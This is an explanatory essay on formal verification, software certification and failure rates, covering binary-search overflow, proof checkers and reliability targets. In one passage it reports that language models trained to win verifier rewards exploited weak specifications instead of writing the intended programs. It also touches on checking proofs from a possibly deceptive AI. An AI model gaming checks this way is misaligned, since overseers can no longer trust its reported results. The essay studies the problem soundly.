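# Formal Software Certification and the Risk of Malfunction in AI Systems

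## Defects, proofs and certificates

Formal verification proves mathematically that a computer program meets its specification, a precise statement, in logic, of what the program must and must not do. Certification turns such a proof, or other evidence, into a statement that people who did not build the program can rely on. Engineers long reserved the heavier forms of proof for critical systems because the work was slow and required specialists. Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook have since used formal methods on their own products, as Carstens and Forscey describe in Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*. Advocates say formal methods find mistakes that testing misses, and some believe they can bring the risk of malfunction close to zero, even for artificial intelligence.

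A small program can illustrate most of the ideas needed to judge that claim. One example is a program that sends out invitations to breast screening. Each night it goes through a register of women, works out each woman's age, and prints a letter for everyone who is due. In this example, a woman is due if she has had her 50th birthday but not yet her 71st, and her last letter went out at least three years ago.

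### From a defect to a malfunction

The programmer means to set the upper limit at "70 or below" but types "below 70". This is a defect, a mistake in a program that can make it do something it should not. It changes nothing for most women on the register. But when the program reaches a woman of 70 whose last letter went out three years ago, it marks her as not due. The computer's memory now holds a wrong value, which engineers call an error. If nobody notices before the post goes out, she gets no invitation, which is the malfunction.

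Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out the standard vocabulary for this chain, in which a fault can cause an error and an error can cause a failure. A bug or defect is one kind of fault, and "malfunction" is another word for a failure. A fault stays dormant until some input activates it. Many errors never affect the program's external behaviour, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it again. The failure of one component is in turn a fault in the larger system that contains it.

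*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council study, describes an outage at the air traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, on 14 September 2004. A countdown timer in the software reached zero and shut the system down, which cut off voice contact between controllers and aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration knew of the bug and had ordered a restart every 30 days until a patch arrived, but the centre did not follow the order. A backup system failed within a minute of taking over. At least five times, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, and onboard collision-avoidance equipment kept them apart. How much harm the defect did therefore depended on a maintenance routine and on devices separate from the faulty program.

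### Malfunctions without a defect in the code

The screening program can also fail women when every line of code does what its programmer intended. Health officials may have specified the wrong age limit, or a clerk may have entered the wrong interval in the settings.

Wrong requirements and wrong settings have both killed people. In Afghanistan, an American soldier used a handheld GPS receiver to set the coordinates of an air strike, saw the low-battery light, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The receiver was designed to reset its coordinates to its own position after a battery change. Three soldiers reportedly died. The code met its requirement, but the requirement was wrong. The National Research Council pointed out that it is easy to require a target to be some safe distance away once somebody has thought of this hazard, but thinking of it is hard. The council's example of a wrong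 setting is the 1997 crash of a Korean airliner in Guam, which a correctly configured altitude warning system would almost certainly have prevented.

Machine learning adds another source of unwanted behaviour. Suppose the screening service uses a model trained on old X-ray images to flag suspicious new ones. The model will miss some tumours because of how it was trained, even though the code that loads the image and does the arithmetic runs as its programmers wrote it.

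According to the National Research Council, bugs in code caused 3 percent of the failures for which software developers were to blame. The council named mistakes about requirements as by far the largest class, followed by poor design for human users. The 3 percent figure is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from one study of fatal accidents, reported in a 2001 book, and the council itself complained that reliable data on software failures hardly exist. Security is to some extent an exception, since the overwhelming majority of reported vulnerabilities are in the code. Removing defects from code could therefore help a great deal against hackers but, if the 3 percent figure is roughly right, would do rather little to prevent fatal accidents.

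### What a test covers and what a proof covers

A tester runs the letter program on a sample of women, for example aged 49, 50, 63 and 71, and compares each result with the right answer. The result depends on three dates: the woman's birth, her last letter and today. If each date can fall anywhere in a century, there are about 49 trillion combinations. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about a year and a half. With a fourth date, such as the day she moved into the district, it would take about 56,000 years.

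Avižienis and colleagues therefore call exhaustive testing "generally impractical". They add that most of the defects left in large programs appear only under rare and intricate combinations of circumstances, which a sample is unlikely to include. The tester must also know the right answer in each case. A tester who misreads the age rule in the same way as the programmer will pass the faulty program.

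A proof leaves the woman's age open. Half of the specification might run as follows:

*For every woman on the register: if 50 ≤ age ≤ 70, and at least 36 months have passed since her last letter, the program prints a letter for her.*

The person or tool constructing the proof works from the program's text, without running it, to show that the conclusion follows for any age between the limits. If the code contains "below 70", the proof fails at exactly 70, even if nobody thought to test a woman of that age. A successful proof covers all 49 trillion combinations.

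However, it covers only what the specification requires. A program that prints a letter for everybody on the register satisfies the statement above, so the specification must also rule out letters to anyone else.

A proof that a program is correct also depends on an accurate mathematical model of the programming language. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two nearly identical programs, one in OCaml and one in Haskell, that multiply the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For *n* = 30, the Haskell program prints the correct 33-digit answer, while the OCaml program incorrectly prints 458793068007522304. OCaml's ordinary whole numbers have a fixed size, which on a current machine is large enough for *n* = 20 but not for *n* = 21. Every test up to 20 will pass, and one can prove the OCaml program correct for *n* from 0 to 20. An attempt to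 prove it correct for all *n* should fail and expose the overflow, but only if the model of OCaml includes the size limit. If the model treats whole numbers as unlimited, the proof will succeed even though the program prints the wrong answer for *n* = 30.

A proof's trusted base is everything that is assumed correct without being proved: the model of the language and the hardware, the compiler, and the software that checks the proof.

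Practitioners report that these methods catch bugs that testing misses. Bernardi and colleagues cite Amazon engineers who reported a bug in the company's DynamoDB database that extensive design reviews, code reviews and tests had missed. This is a single case from people already persuaded of the method, and it does not show how often such bugs occur.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a program meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification was the right one. A proof of the program does not show that the specification was right.

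The invitation program has a real counterpart. In 2018 the British health secretary disclosed that many women had never received the invitation to their final routine breast screening, and blamed a "computer algorithm failure". According to an estimate at the time, 135 to 270 women may have had their lives shortened. The final report, which Bernardi and colleagues summarise, found that the root cause was a mismatch between how the national service specifications expressed age and how the IT system defined it.

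A proof that the program met the IT system's own definition of age could have succeeded, and the women would still not have received letters. A proof against the national specification might have helped indirectly, because someone would first have had to define "age" in logic and could have noticed the two readings then. Writing a formal specification often raises such questions, but settling them correctly depends on knowledge of the screening service, which no proof tool provides.

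Avižienis and colleagues define a failure by the system's purpose rather than its written specification. A system can therefore meet its specification in full and still fail. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure.

### Two kinds of certificate

The word "certificate" has two senses here, and much of the disagreement over certified software comes from running them together.

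A proof certificate is a record of a proof that a separate program can check step by step. Shao (2010), in *Certified Software*, defines certified software as a machine-executable program C plus a formal proof P, checkable by computer, that C is free of bugs with respect to a particular claim S. Finding P may take people years, but checking it is mechanical, and the checker can be small enough for a person to verify by hand. A customer therefore need not trust the supplier or the supplier's tools.

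Shao listed four remaining risks: the underlying logic could be inconsistent, the checker could have a bug, the model of the machine could differ from the hardware, and the claim S could fail to capture the human or physical world. He thought the first three manageable. He deliberately set the fourth aside, arguing that nobody can formally certify human behaviour or predict the physical world, whereas the behaviour of a program on a well-defined machine is a mathematical object.

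Regulatory certification is a finding by an authority or accredited body that a product meets a standard, and it often includes no proof. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, evaluators grade products from 1 to 7. The National Research Council reported in 2007 that the scheme required formal specification only from level 5 upwards, and that only 7 of more than 400 certified products other than smartcards had reached that level. At lower levels, evaluators mostly reviewed documents and test results.

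Windows 2000 earned level 4 after an evaluation that cost many millions of dollars, but users kept finding many vulnerabilities in it. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities before anyone had evaluated it, which Microsoft credited to better checking of the code during development. The comparison rests on Microsoft's own account, from a member of the council's committee, but it is still a good reason not to assume that certified software has been proved correct.

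Bender, Maibaum and colleagues (2011) replied directly to Shao in *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification*. They see certification as a judgement that assessors make once they have enough evidence to be confident that a product is acceptable. That evidence includes proofs, but also test results, hazard analyses, trials and the qualifications of staff. A program can satisfy its specification and still be unsafe to use, first of all because the specification may be unsafe.

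Bender and colleagues give the example of the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario. Engineers there proved that all of the shutdown software, tens of thousands of lines, met formal requirements. They could do this because they had kept it physically and logically separate from the control software, which had about half a million lines and which they certified to a much lower level. The proof was important to the case presented to the regulators, but Bender and colleagues write that there was "a lot more to it than that".

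The two sides agree more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Shao accepted that a system built on proved code may still not function properly, and his critics accept that a proof is good evidence about code. They differ over whether "certified" should describe the proved code or the whole system. The broader usage is safer when assessing the risk of malfunction, because malfunctions happen to whole systems. *Findings and Recommendations*, a later chapter of the National Academies' 2007 study, similarly concludes that the case for dependability will usually need informal argument, formal proof and automatic checks together, even for a relatively simple system.

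### The three layers of an AI system

The phrase "a certified AI system" could refer to the trained model, such as the network that reads the X-ray images, to the software that trains and runs the model, or to the larger system in which the model operates. For the screening service, that larger system includes the register, the letter program, the radiologists and the patients.

Everything above about defects and proofs applies to the software, which people write in the ordinary way. The trained model is different because it is a neural network, a long list of numbers that a training program has adjusted until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody wrote a rule for recognising a tumour, for example, that a reviewer could read. The code that people did write only multiplies and adds those numbers, and it does this in the same way whether the answer is right or wrong.

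Wing (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, a lecture by a computer scientist, puts the difference into notation. For an ordinary program, verification asks whether

E, M ⊨ P

holds, that is, whether the program M, working in the environment E, has the property P. For a trained model she writes D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data that the model will meet. In the screening service D would have to cover images that the hospital has not yet taken, perhaps on machines that it has not yet bought. Any proof then rests on an assumption about future patients and equipment. P changes as well. Instead of a yes-or-no condition on a birthday it may be a statement about probabilities or about continuous quantities, such as how far the output can move when the image changes slightly.

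A proof about one layer of a system does not cover the next. A model can miss tumours even if its arithmetic library has no defects, and even a model that found every tumour could not help a woman who was never sent her screening invitation.

### The near-zero claim and the evidence for it

The claim under examination is that formal certification finds the defects in a system and leaves a risk of malfunction close to zero. Wing comes close to the first half of this claim for ordinary programs, saying that formal verification lets people build, and be sure that they have built, "bug-free software". Shao more carefully describes his programs as free of bugs only with respect to a stated claim. A White House report quoted by Bernardi and colleagues makes a still narrower claim, that entire classes of bugs can be eliminated.

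One well-known trial gives the claim some initial support. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, loaded flight-control software built with formal methods into a helicopter's computer and invited expert hackers to break in, but they failed to gain control. Carstens and Forscey cite the trial to recommend the method, yet they conclude that formal verification "cannot guarantee perfect security". The trial shows that one system withstood one group of attackers, but it does not establish a failure rate.

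Several kinds of evidence bear on the two halves of the claim. For the first half, there are counts of the defects people find when they try to prove existing code correct, and controlled comparisons of software built with and without proof, which can indicate how much of any improvement came from the proof. For the second half, theory has to establish what a proof implies about the chance of failure, relative to the target rate an industry sets. Audits of software that has already been proved correct show which defects remain, and service records, where they exist, show how often certified products fail in use. For trained models, benchmarks measure how large a network and what sort of property current tools can handle. Expert argument has to cover what nobody has yet measured, which includes much about AI systems that work among people.

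## How a proof exposes a defect

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by comparing it with the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain a match, and repeating on the other half. A list of a million entries takes at most 20 comparisons. The version below searches a list *a* of *n* numbers, in positions 0 to *n* − 1, and returns the position of *key*, or −1 if *key* is absent. Division drops any remainder.

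```
low = 0
high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2
    if a[mid] < key:         low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:    high = mid - 1
    else:                    return mid
return -1
```

The line that computes *mid* has a defect that makes it fail, but only on lists of more than about a billion entries. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) described how the defect went unnoticed in two well-known programs. Jon Bentley proved the first correct and then tested it for his 1986 textbook, *Programming Pearls*. Bloch wrote the second for the standard Java library, where people used it for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. Lists that long were inconceivable when Bentley wrote, but by 2006 they were common at Google.

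### The specification and the loop invariant

A proof needs a precondition, which states what must hold before the program runs, and a postcondition, which states what must hold afterwards. For binary search the precondition is that the list is in order:

*n ≥ 0, and a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever 0 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ n − 1.*

The postcondition covers both kinds of answer:

*If the result r is 0 or more, then r ≤ n − 1 and a[r] = key. If the result is −1, then a[k] ≠ key for every k from 0 to n − 1.*

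Marché and Filliâtre, in *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, write almost the same specification in a notation that a verification tool can read. They require the list to be sorted only for the answer −1, because any position the program returns holds the key even if the list is unsorted, but in an unsorted list the program can miss a key that is there and return −1.

The standard way to connect the two conditions comes from Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He wrote P{Q}R to mean that if P holds before program Q starts, then R holds when Q finishes, and he gave a proof rule for each construct in a small programming language. His rule for assignment works backwards. For a statement about *x* to hold after the program sets *x* to *f*, the same statement with *f* in place of *x* must hold before. Any condition the proof requires of *mid* therefore becomes a condition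 on (*low* + *high*)/2.

Loops are harder, because nobody can say in advance how many times a loop will run. Hoare's rule uses a loop invariant, a statement I that stays true from one round to the next. If B is the test at the top of the loop and S is the body, the rule runs:

*If (I and B){S}I, then I{while B do S}(I and not B).*

A person usually has to think of the invariant. For binary search it can be:

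*0 ≤ low, high ≤ n − 1, and every position that holds the key lies between low and high.*

This is true at the start, when *low* and *high* mark the two ends of the list. Suppose it is true at the beginning of a round and *a*[*mid*] is smaller than the key. Because the list is in order, no position up to *mid* can hold the key, so the program can safely raise *low* to *mid* + 1. The same argument applies in reverse when *a*[*mid*] is larger. If the loop ends without a match, *low* has passed *high* and no positions are left between them, so the answer −1 is correct.

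The argument has taken for granted that position *mid* exists and that each round shrinks the range. Both follow if *mid* lies between *low* and *high*, since the range then loses at least the position *mid* itself. The proof of the whole program therefore comes down to one condition on the line that computes *mid*:

*For all low and high: if 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ n − 1, then low ≤ (low + high)/2 ≤ high.*

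In ordinary arithmetic, half the sum of *low* and *high* lies between them, because the sum is at least twice *low* and at most twice *high*. Bentley also assumed ordinary arithmetic when he described the line in his book as setting the midpoint to the average of the two ends.

### The counterexample and the repair

Java's version uses 32-bit integers, the largest of which is 2,147,483,647. When a sum exceeds this, the machine keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which here amounts to subtracting 4,294,967,296. The condition therefore has to hold for this wrapped arithmetic.

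A solver, a program that automatically decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, can settle the matter. The verification tool gives it the opposite of what the engineer hopes to prove: find values with 0 ≤ *low* ≤ *high* for which *mid* falls outside the range. If no such values exist, the original condition always holds. But they do exist, for example:

| Quantity | Value |
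|---|---|
| *low* | 1,500,000,000 |
| *high* | 2,000,000,000 |
| *low* + *high*, exact | 3,500,000,000 |
| *low* + *high*, in 32 bits | −794,967,296 |
| *mid* | −397,483,648 |

The program would then try to read position −397,483,648. In Java this raises an error, and in C the results are unpredictable.

A solver may return any pair that satisfies the conditions. The documentation of SBV, Levent Erkok's tool for checking Haskell programs with a solver, uses this defect as an example and shows a counterexample with a midpoint of −1,056,964,604. The documentation for an older release shows a different pair, with a midpoint of −4,097.

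The engineer still has to check whether the program can reach the values that the solver found. Binary search never reaches the pair in the table, because an earlier sum would already have overflowed, but the pair still exposes a real defect in the right line. For example, if the list has 2,000,000,001 entries and the key is near the end, *mid* is 1,000,000,000 in the first round, and the program raises *low* to 1,000,000,001. In the second round the sum is 3,000,000,001, which wraps to −1,294,967,295, and the search fails.

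Bloch's repair replaces the line with

*mid = low + (high − low)/2.*

Since *low* is not negative, *high* − *low* is at most *high* and fits in 32 bits. Adding half of that difference to *low* gives at most *high*, which also fits, so the condition now holds for every permitted pair. For the pair in the table, the new line gives 1,750,000,000. SBV finds no overflow in the repaired line and proves that the answer always equals the midpoint computed with 64-bit integers, which are large enough for the exact sum. *Binary Search, Java version*, an example from the French verification group Toccata, includes the corresponding inequality, *x* ≤ *x* + (*y* − *x*)/2 ≤ *y*, as a lemma.

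These demonstrations make the tools look slightly better than they are, because someone had to request the overflow check. According to *Overflow Checking*, a documentation page for Gobra, a verifier for Go programs, the user has to switch the check on. With it on, Gobra flags the old line and passes the repaired one. Gobra also assumes 64-bit integers by default, although Go's ordinary integers can have either 32 or 64 bits. An engineer who had never thought about overflow could have left the option off and obtained a proof of the faulty program.

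### Four techniques

The calculation above is an example of deductive verification with a solver. The engineer supplies the program, its precondition and postcondition, and the loop invariants. A tool such as Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then derives conditions like the one on *mid* and passes them to the solver. The tool reports that every condition holds or identifies the one it could not prove, sometimes with a counterexample. Researchers have built related solvers for neural networks.

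The usual problem is that the tool rejects a correct program. If the engineer forgets to put 0 ≤ *low* in the invariant, the solver can return *low* = *high* = −10 as a counterexample to the repaired program, although *low* never becomes negative. Tan (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that a correct program with a correct specification may still fail to verify until somebody adds stronger invariants or helper lemmas. The solver may also time out without an answer.

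In interactive theorem proving, a person states a theorem in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle and builds its proof with commands that split the goal into smaller goals. The result is either a proof that the assistant has checked or a list of goals that remain open. People can prove much richer statements this way than a solver could settle alone, and the best-known example is the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel. However, when a goal remains open, the person cannot tell from that alone whether the theorem is false or they have not yet found the argument.

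Writing a proof is also slow. In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck cite a 1,000-line compiler optimisation whose proof took about 10,000 lines and more than a year of an expert's time. Tan says published projects commonly have three to ten lines of proof per line of code.

A model checker explores every state that a finite-state system can reach to determine whether a property holds. The user does not have to supply an invariant. If the property fails, the checker returns the sequence of steps that leads to the failure, which engineers find very useful. The method suits circuits and network protocols, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components, so the checker may run out of memory or time. Forty components that can each be on or off have about 1.1 trillion combinations.

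Bounded model checking reduces the work by examining only runs up to a chosen length. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, recommend it for numerical errors and memory faults that ordinary testing often misses. If the bound is too short, the check can miss defects. A check of binary search limited to one round of the loop would find nothing wrong, because *low* is still 0 and the sum cannot overflow. A bound of 31 rounds covers every list whose length fits in a 32-bit integer, if the checker does not fix the list's length or contents in advance.

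Abstract interpretation analyzes a program using approximations instead of exact values. A simple version records only the smallest and largest value each variable could have. The method needs little from the user beyond the program, and it returns a list of places where something might go wrong. Namjoshi and Zuck report that engineers routinely run abstract interpretation tools on programs of several million lines, usually to look for particular faults such as overflow rather than to prove full correctness.

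This approach can produce false alarms. In binary search, the simple version would record that *low* and *high* can each be anything from 0 to 2,147,483,646. It would correctly warn that their sum may be too large, but it would also warn about the repaired line, because it does not record that *low* never exceeds *high* at that point. Using only the two ranges, it would calculate that *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2 could reach 3,221,225,469. A more elaborate analysis can track relations between variables and avoid some of these warnings, but it requires more computation.

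### Rice's theorem and the reply to it

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no tool can take any program and any specification and always return the right verdict. His theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program is a correct search, meaning one that always finishes with the right answer. Take any program A and any input to it, and write a new program that runs A on that input, ignores the output, and then performs the repaired binary search. The new program is a correct search if A eventually stops, but it never answers if A runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore reveal whether A stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this in all cases,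 so the checker cannot exist.

No automatic method can therefore be sound (never reporting a false property as proved), complete (proving every true property) and certain to finish on arbitrary programs. Each of the four techniques falls short in at least one respect. Abstract interpretation is incomplete, so it raises false alarms. Deductive verification needs a person to supply the invariants and can still end without a verdict. Interactive proving gives up most of the automation. Ordinary model checking handles only finite systems, and bounded model checking does not cover runs beyond its bound.

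Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem does not apply to real computers, because they are finite. But even a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is too many to check exhaustively in practice.

Engineers need to prove only the programs they choose to write, not arbitrary programs. If the tool cannot prove a line, they can rewrite it, add an invariant or use simpler constructs, and they can withhold the program until the proof succeeds. Some correct programs will fail this test, but usually another program does the same job and passes. Hoare accepted this tradeoff in 1969, when he wrote that "reliability can be purchased only at the price of simplicity".

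The reply is convincing for new software written with a proof in mind, but less so for millions of lines of existing code or a program from a stranger. The recipient of a stranger's program can ask for a proof. George Necula proposed this in the 1990s as proof-carrying code, in which the recipient runs the program only if its proof certificate checks. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending the idea to code written by AI systems, with hardware that runs only code with a valid proof.

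### Programs that certify their own answers

A program can also produce a certificate for each answer it gives, which Namjoshi and Zuck call self-certification. This is much easier than proving that every possible answer will be right. In their main example, a sorting program outputs the sorted list and a table showing each entry's position in the original list. A separate checker confirms that the output is in order, that each entry matches the original at the stated position, and that the table uses every position exactly once. This takes time proportional to the length of the list. The checker works for any sorting method, and Namjoshi and Zuck proved it correct.

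Binary search can do the same. For the answer "position *r*", the checker needs only to look up *a*[*r*]. For the answer −1, the program could name two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger than the key. In a sorted list, that settles the matter. (If the key lies beyond one end of the list, the end entry is enough.)

Proving one kind of compiler optimisation correct had taken more than a person-year, while a version that produced certificates took three person-weeks and 200 extra lines of code. The guarantee is weaker, though, because an invalid certificate stops a wrong answer from going any further but does not supply the right one. A spreadsheet can then show an error message, but an aircraft's flight controls still have to do something. Namjoshi and Zuck leave open how to certify programs that never stop, such as operating systems, and machine-learning models whose specification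 is imprecise.

### Why it does not matter who found the proof

A full formal proof is a list of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. Hoare printed such a proof for a program that divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. It has 12 lines, and beside each he noted the axiom or rule he had used and any earlier lines he had applied it to. A reader can check a line by looking up the rule and seeing whether the statements have the right form. This takes no insight, and Hoare called such proofs "excessively tedious".

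Finding a proof is a different task from checking one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, and somebody has to guess the useful intermediate steps. Proof assistants such as Lean therefore separate the two tasks. A person, a search program or a language model can propose steps by any method, and the assistant turns them into a complete formal proof. A small part of the assistant, the kernel, then checks that proof against the rules of the logic and rejects any step that breaks them.

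Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends only on the statement and the proof, not on whether the proof came from a professor, a faulty search program or an AI system trying to deceive its users. If the kernel is correct and accepts the proof, the theorem holds. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose proof checker is just 300 lines of Python. Their rule is that an AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker.

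Tools that rely directly on a solver offer less protection. Solvers are large, highly optimised programs, and Namjoshi and Zuck warn that they have bugs. When a solver finds a counterexample, anyone can check it with a calculator, as with the two numbers in the table above. When it reports that no counterexample exists, the user has to trust it or ask for evidence. Many solvers for purely logical formulas can now produce a proof of this result, which a separate program can check step by step.

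A valid proof of the wrong statement is still dangerous, and AI systems have turned out to be good at finding such statements. Tan trained language models to write verified Dafny programs and rewarded them whenever the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After he removed the tasks with weak specifications, a further round of training raised the success rate from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. The verifier was correct in both cases, because the programs met the specifications it was given. Someone who receives a proof from an AI can let the kernel check the proof but needs to read the statement carefully.

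### The three conditions behind every theorem

A theorem about a program supports a conclusion about its behaviour in use only if the specification describes what people wanted, the formal model matches the real program, and the rest of the trusted base is correct. Audits of verified software have found failures of each kind.

Even the two-sentence specification of binary search is easy to get wrong. Suppose a program overwrites the whole list with copies of the key and returns 0. If the postcondition refers to the list as it stands at the end, this program satisfies it for every list with at least one entry, because *a*[0] equals the key. The specification must also require the program to leave the list unchanged. Hoare's theorem about his division program has a different gap. He proved that when the program finishes, *x* = *r* + *y* × *q* and the remainder *r* is smaller than *y*. The theorem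 is still true when *y* is 0, even though the program then subtracts zero forever. Hoare pointed out that a proof in his notation does not show that a program stops. Engineers who need to know that must prove it separately, for example with an argument like the one about the shrinking range in binary search.

The overflow defect is a failure of the formal model, as in the OCaml factorial program. Bentley reasoned about whole numbers of unlimited size, but the machine used 32 bits. In 1969 Hoare had already listed three things a machine might do when a result is too large: stop, return the largest number it can represent, or wrap round. If the machine returned the largest number, the midpoint for the pair from the table would be 1,073,741,823, which is no longer negative but is still below *low*. Hoare wanted programmers either to write proofs that hold in all three cases or to state which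 case they rely on as a condition for using the program.

Even a repair can be based on the wrong model. Bloch had suggested a different way of computing the midpoint in C, but he corrected it in 2008 after an engineer at Nokia pointed out that the C standard leaves the result undefined when the sum of two signed integers overflows. The original repair might have worked on many machines, but the standard didn't guarantee it.

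Hoare thought that one could in principle also prove the compiler and circuits in the trusted base correct, and that confidence would then be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Where engineers can't do this, they can reduce the risk by checking the same certificate with several independent tools, which are unlikely to all have the same bug.

Bloch concluded that a proof is not enough and that programmers must test as well. He is right about these last two conditions, because a test runs the real compiled program on a real machine and so can reveal a false assumption in the proof. But the test has to reach the case where the assumption fails. Bentley both proved and tested his program, and the defect lasted another two decades.

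## From a proof to a failure rate

A proof either succeeds or fails, but the authorities that license aircraft and nuclear reactors want to know how often a system will go wrong. Software does not wear out, so its failure rate depends on its inputs. The faulty binary search, for example, became more likely to fail as lists grew longer, although the program had not changed.

### One failure in a billion hours

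The best-known target comes from civil aviation. Under US guidance, a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire life of an aircraft type. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) turns this into a number. One hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million flight hours. If engineers identify ten possible catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, or 100 in total, each should occur at most about once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Some targets are stricter, such as the limit of 10⁻¹² per hour for an urban train processor mentioned in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

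Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which falls below 5 percent once λ exceeds −ln(0.05)/T. A test of T hours without a failure therefore supports the following claim at 95 percent confidence:

*λ ≤ −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.*

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, T must be about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, does a similar calculation for a limit ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. It finds that the average wait for a single failure would be 1.1 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000.

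Engineers have tried to shorten the wait by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test records from a command-and-control system in this way. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. Progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it has not.

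Another approach is to run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, side by side. If three versions each failed independently on one input in 1,000, all three would fail together on one in a billion. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Tests also cannot establish independence at the required level. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

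Testing works better for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second, but a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second. Rushby considers it feasible to measure failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000 by random testing that matches real use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny ever setting a fixed limit. They say that faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, but confidence then depends on whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are right.

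Butler and Finelli concluded that, for the most critical systems, only extrapolation or "nonexperimental reasoning" can justify preferring formal verification to other methods. Aviation rules avoid this difficulty by prescribing how developers must build and check software, without requiring them to measure its failure rate.

### The probability of perfection

Bev Littlewood suggested in 2000 that assessors should estimate the chance that a program has no defects that matter. A program is perfect in this sense if it will never fail, however long people use it. This is a stronger condition than correctness, because the written requirements must be right as well. Whatever the assessor believes about perfection, the chance of failure on a given occasion is

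*P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect).*

A perfect program never fails, so the first product is zero, which leaves

*P(fails) = P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect).*

If a program has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, and an imperfect program would fail once in 1,000 uses, the chance of failure on each use is 1 in 100,000. An assessor who doesn't know how often an imperfect program would fail can assume that it always does, and the chance of failure is then at most 1 percent. Rushby (2010), in *What Does V&V Achieve?*, points out that conventional assessments treat the software as certainly imperfect, so any lower probability of imperfection improves the estimate.

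Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain how a program can have a probability of imperfection even though it is either perfect or not. They suggest imagining all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same task with the same methods. The probability of imperfection is the share of those programs that would ever fail. Nobody knows this share, so the assessor has to form a belief about it from the available evidence, such as a formal proof.

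At a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the chance of at least one failure in the fleet's 10 million hours is about 1 percent. An assessor who is 99 percent sure that the software is perfect can also put that chance at no more than 1 percent, without billions of hours of testing. But this confidence supports a weaker claim about any particular flight. A constant rate spreads the risk evenly over the years, whereas an imperfect program might fail on its first day, so 99 percent confidence in perfection shows only that the chance of failure in the first hour is at most 1 percent.

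### How a proved program can still be imperfect

Rushby lists the ways a formal proof can mislead and suggests how to counter each one. Some of his countermeasures refer to a safety case, the documented argument that a whole system is acceptably safe.

| Hazard | Rushby's countermeasure |
|---|---|
| The requirements or assumptions are wrong. | Use the proved program as a simple backup or monitor, and take its requirements directly from the safety case. |
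| The formal specification contradicts itself, so anything follows from it. | Build it from definitions that cannot introduce a contradiction, or show that some model satisfies all the axioms. |
| The formal specification is consistent but does not express what people meant. | Try to prove statements that ought to follow, look for counterexamples to statements that ought not to, and run the specification as a program. |
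| The proof has gaps, for example between the design and the code, or between tools that interpret a notation differently. | Prove as much as is practicable, then generate tests from the most detailed specification and run them on the real machine. |
| The proof tool accepts a false theorem. | Use a tool with a small kernel, or check its proofs with one or more independent checkers. |

Rushby worries most about specifications that do not express what people meant. He cites a study that used mechanical analysis to check specifications written in the Z notation, some of them from industry, and found flaws in most. Others have found mistakes in his own specifications, though none invalidated his theorems. He ranks gaps in the proof second and faulty proof tools a distant third. All the major tools have had flaws, but he knew of no false theorem that had been used outside the tool.

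For a program that needs a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴, Rushby would accept about 10⁻⁴ for mistakes in the formal statements, about the same for gaps, and 10⁻⁵ or less for the tools. These add up to about twice the target, but he offers them only as orders of magnitude. He bases the ranking on personal experience.

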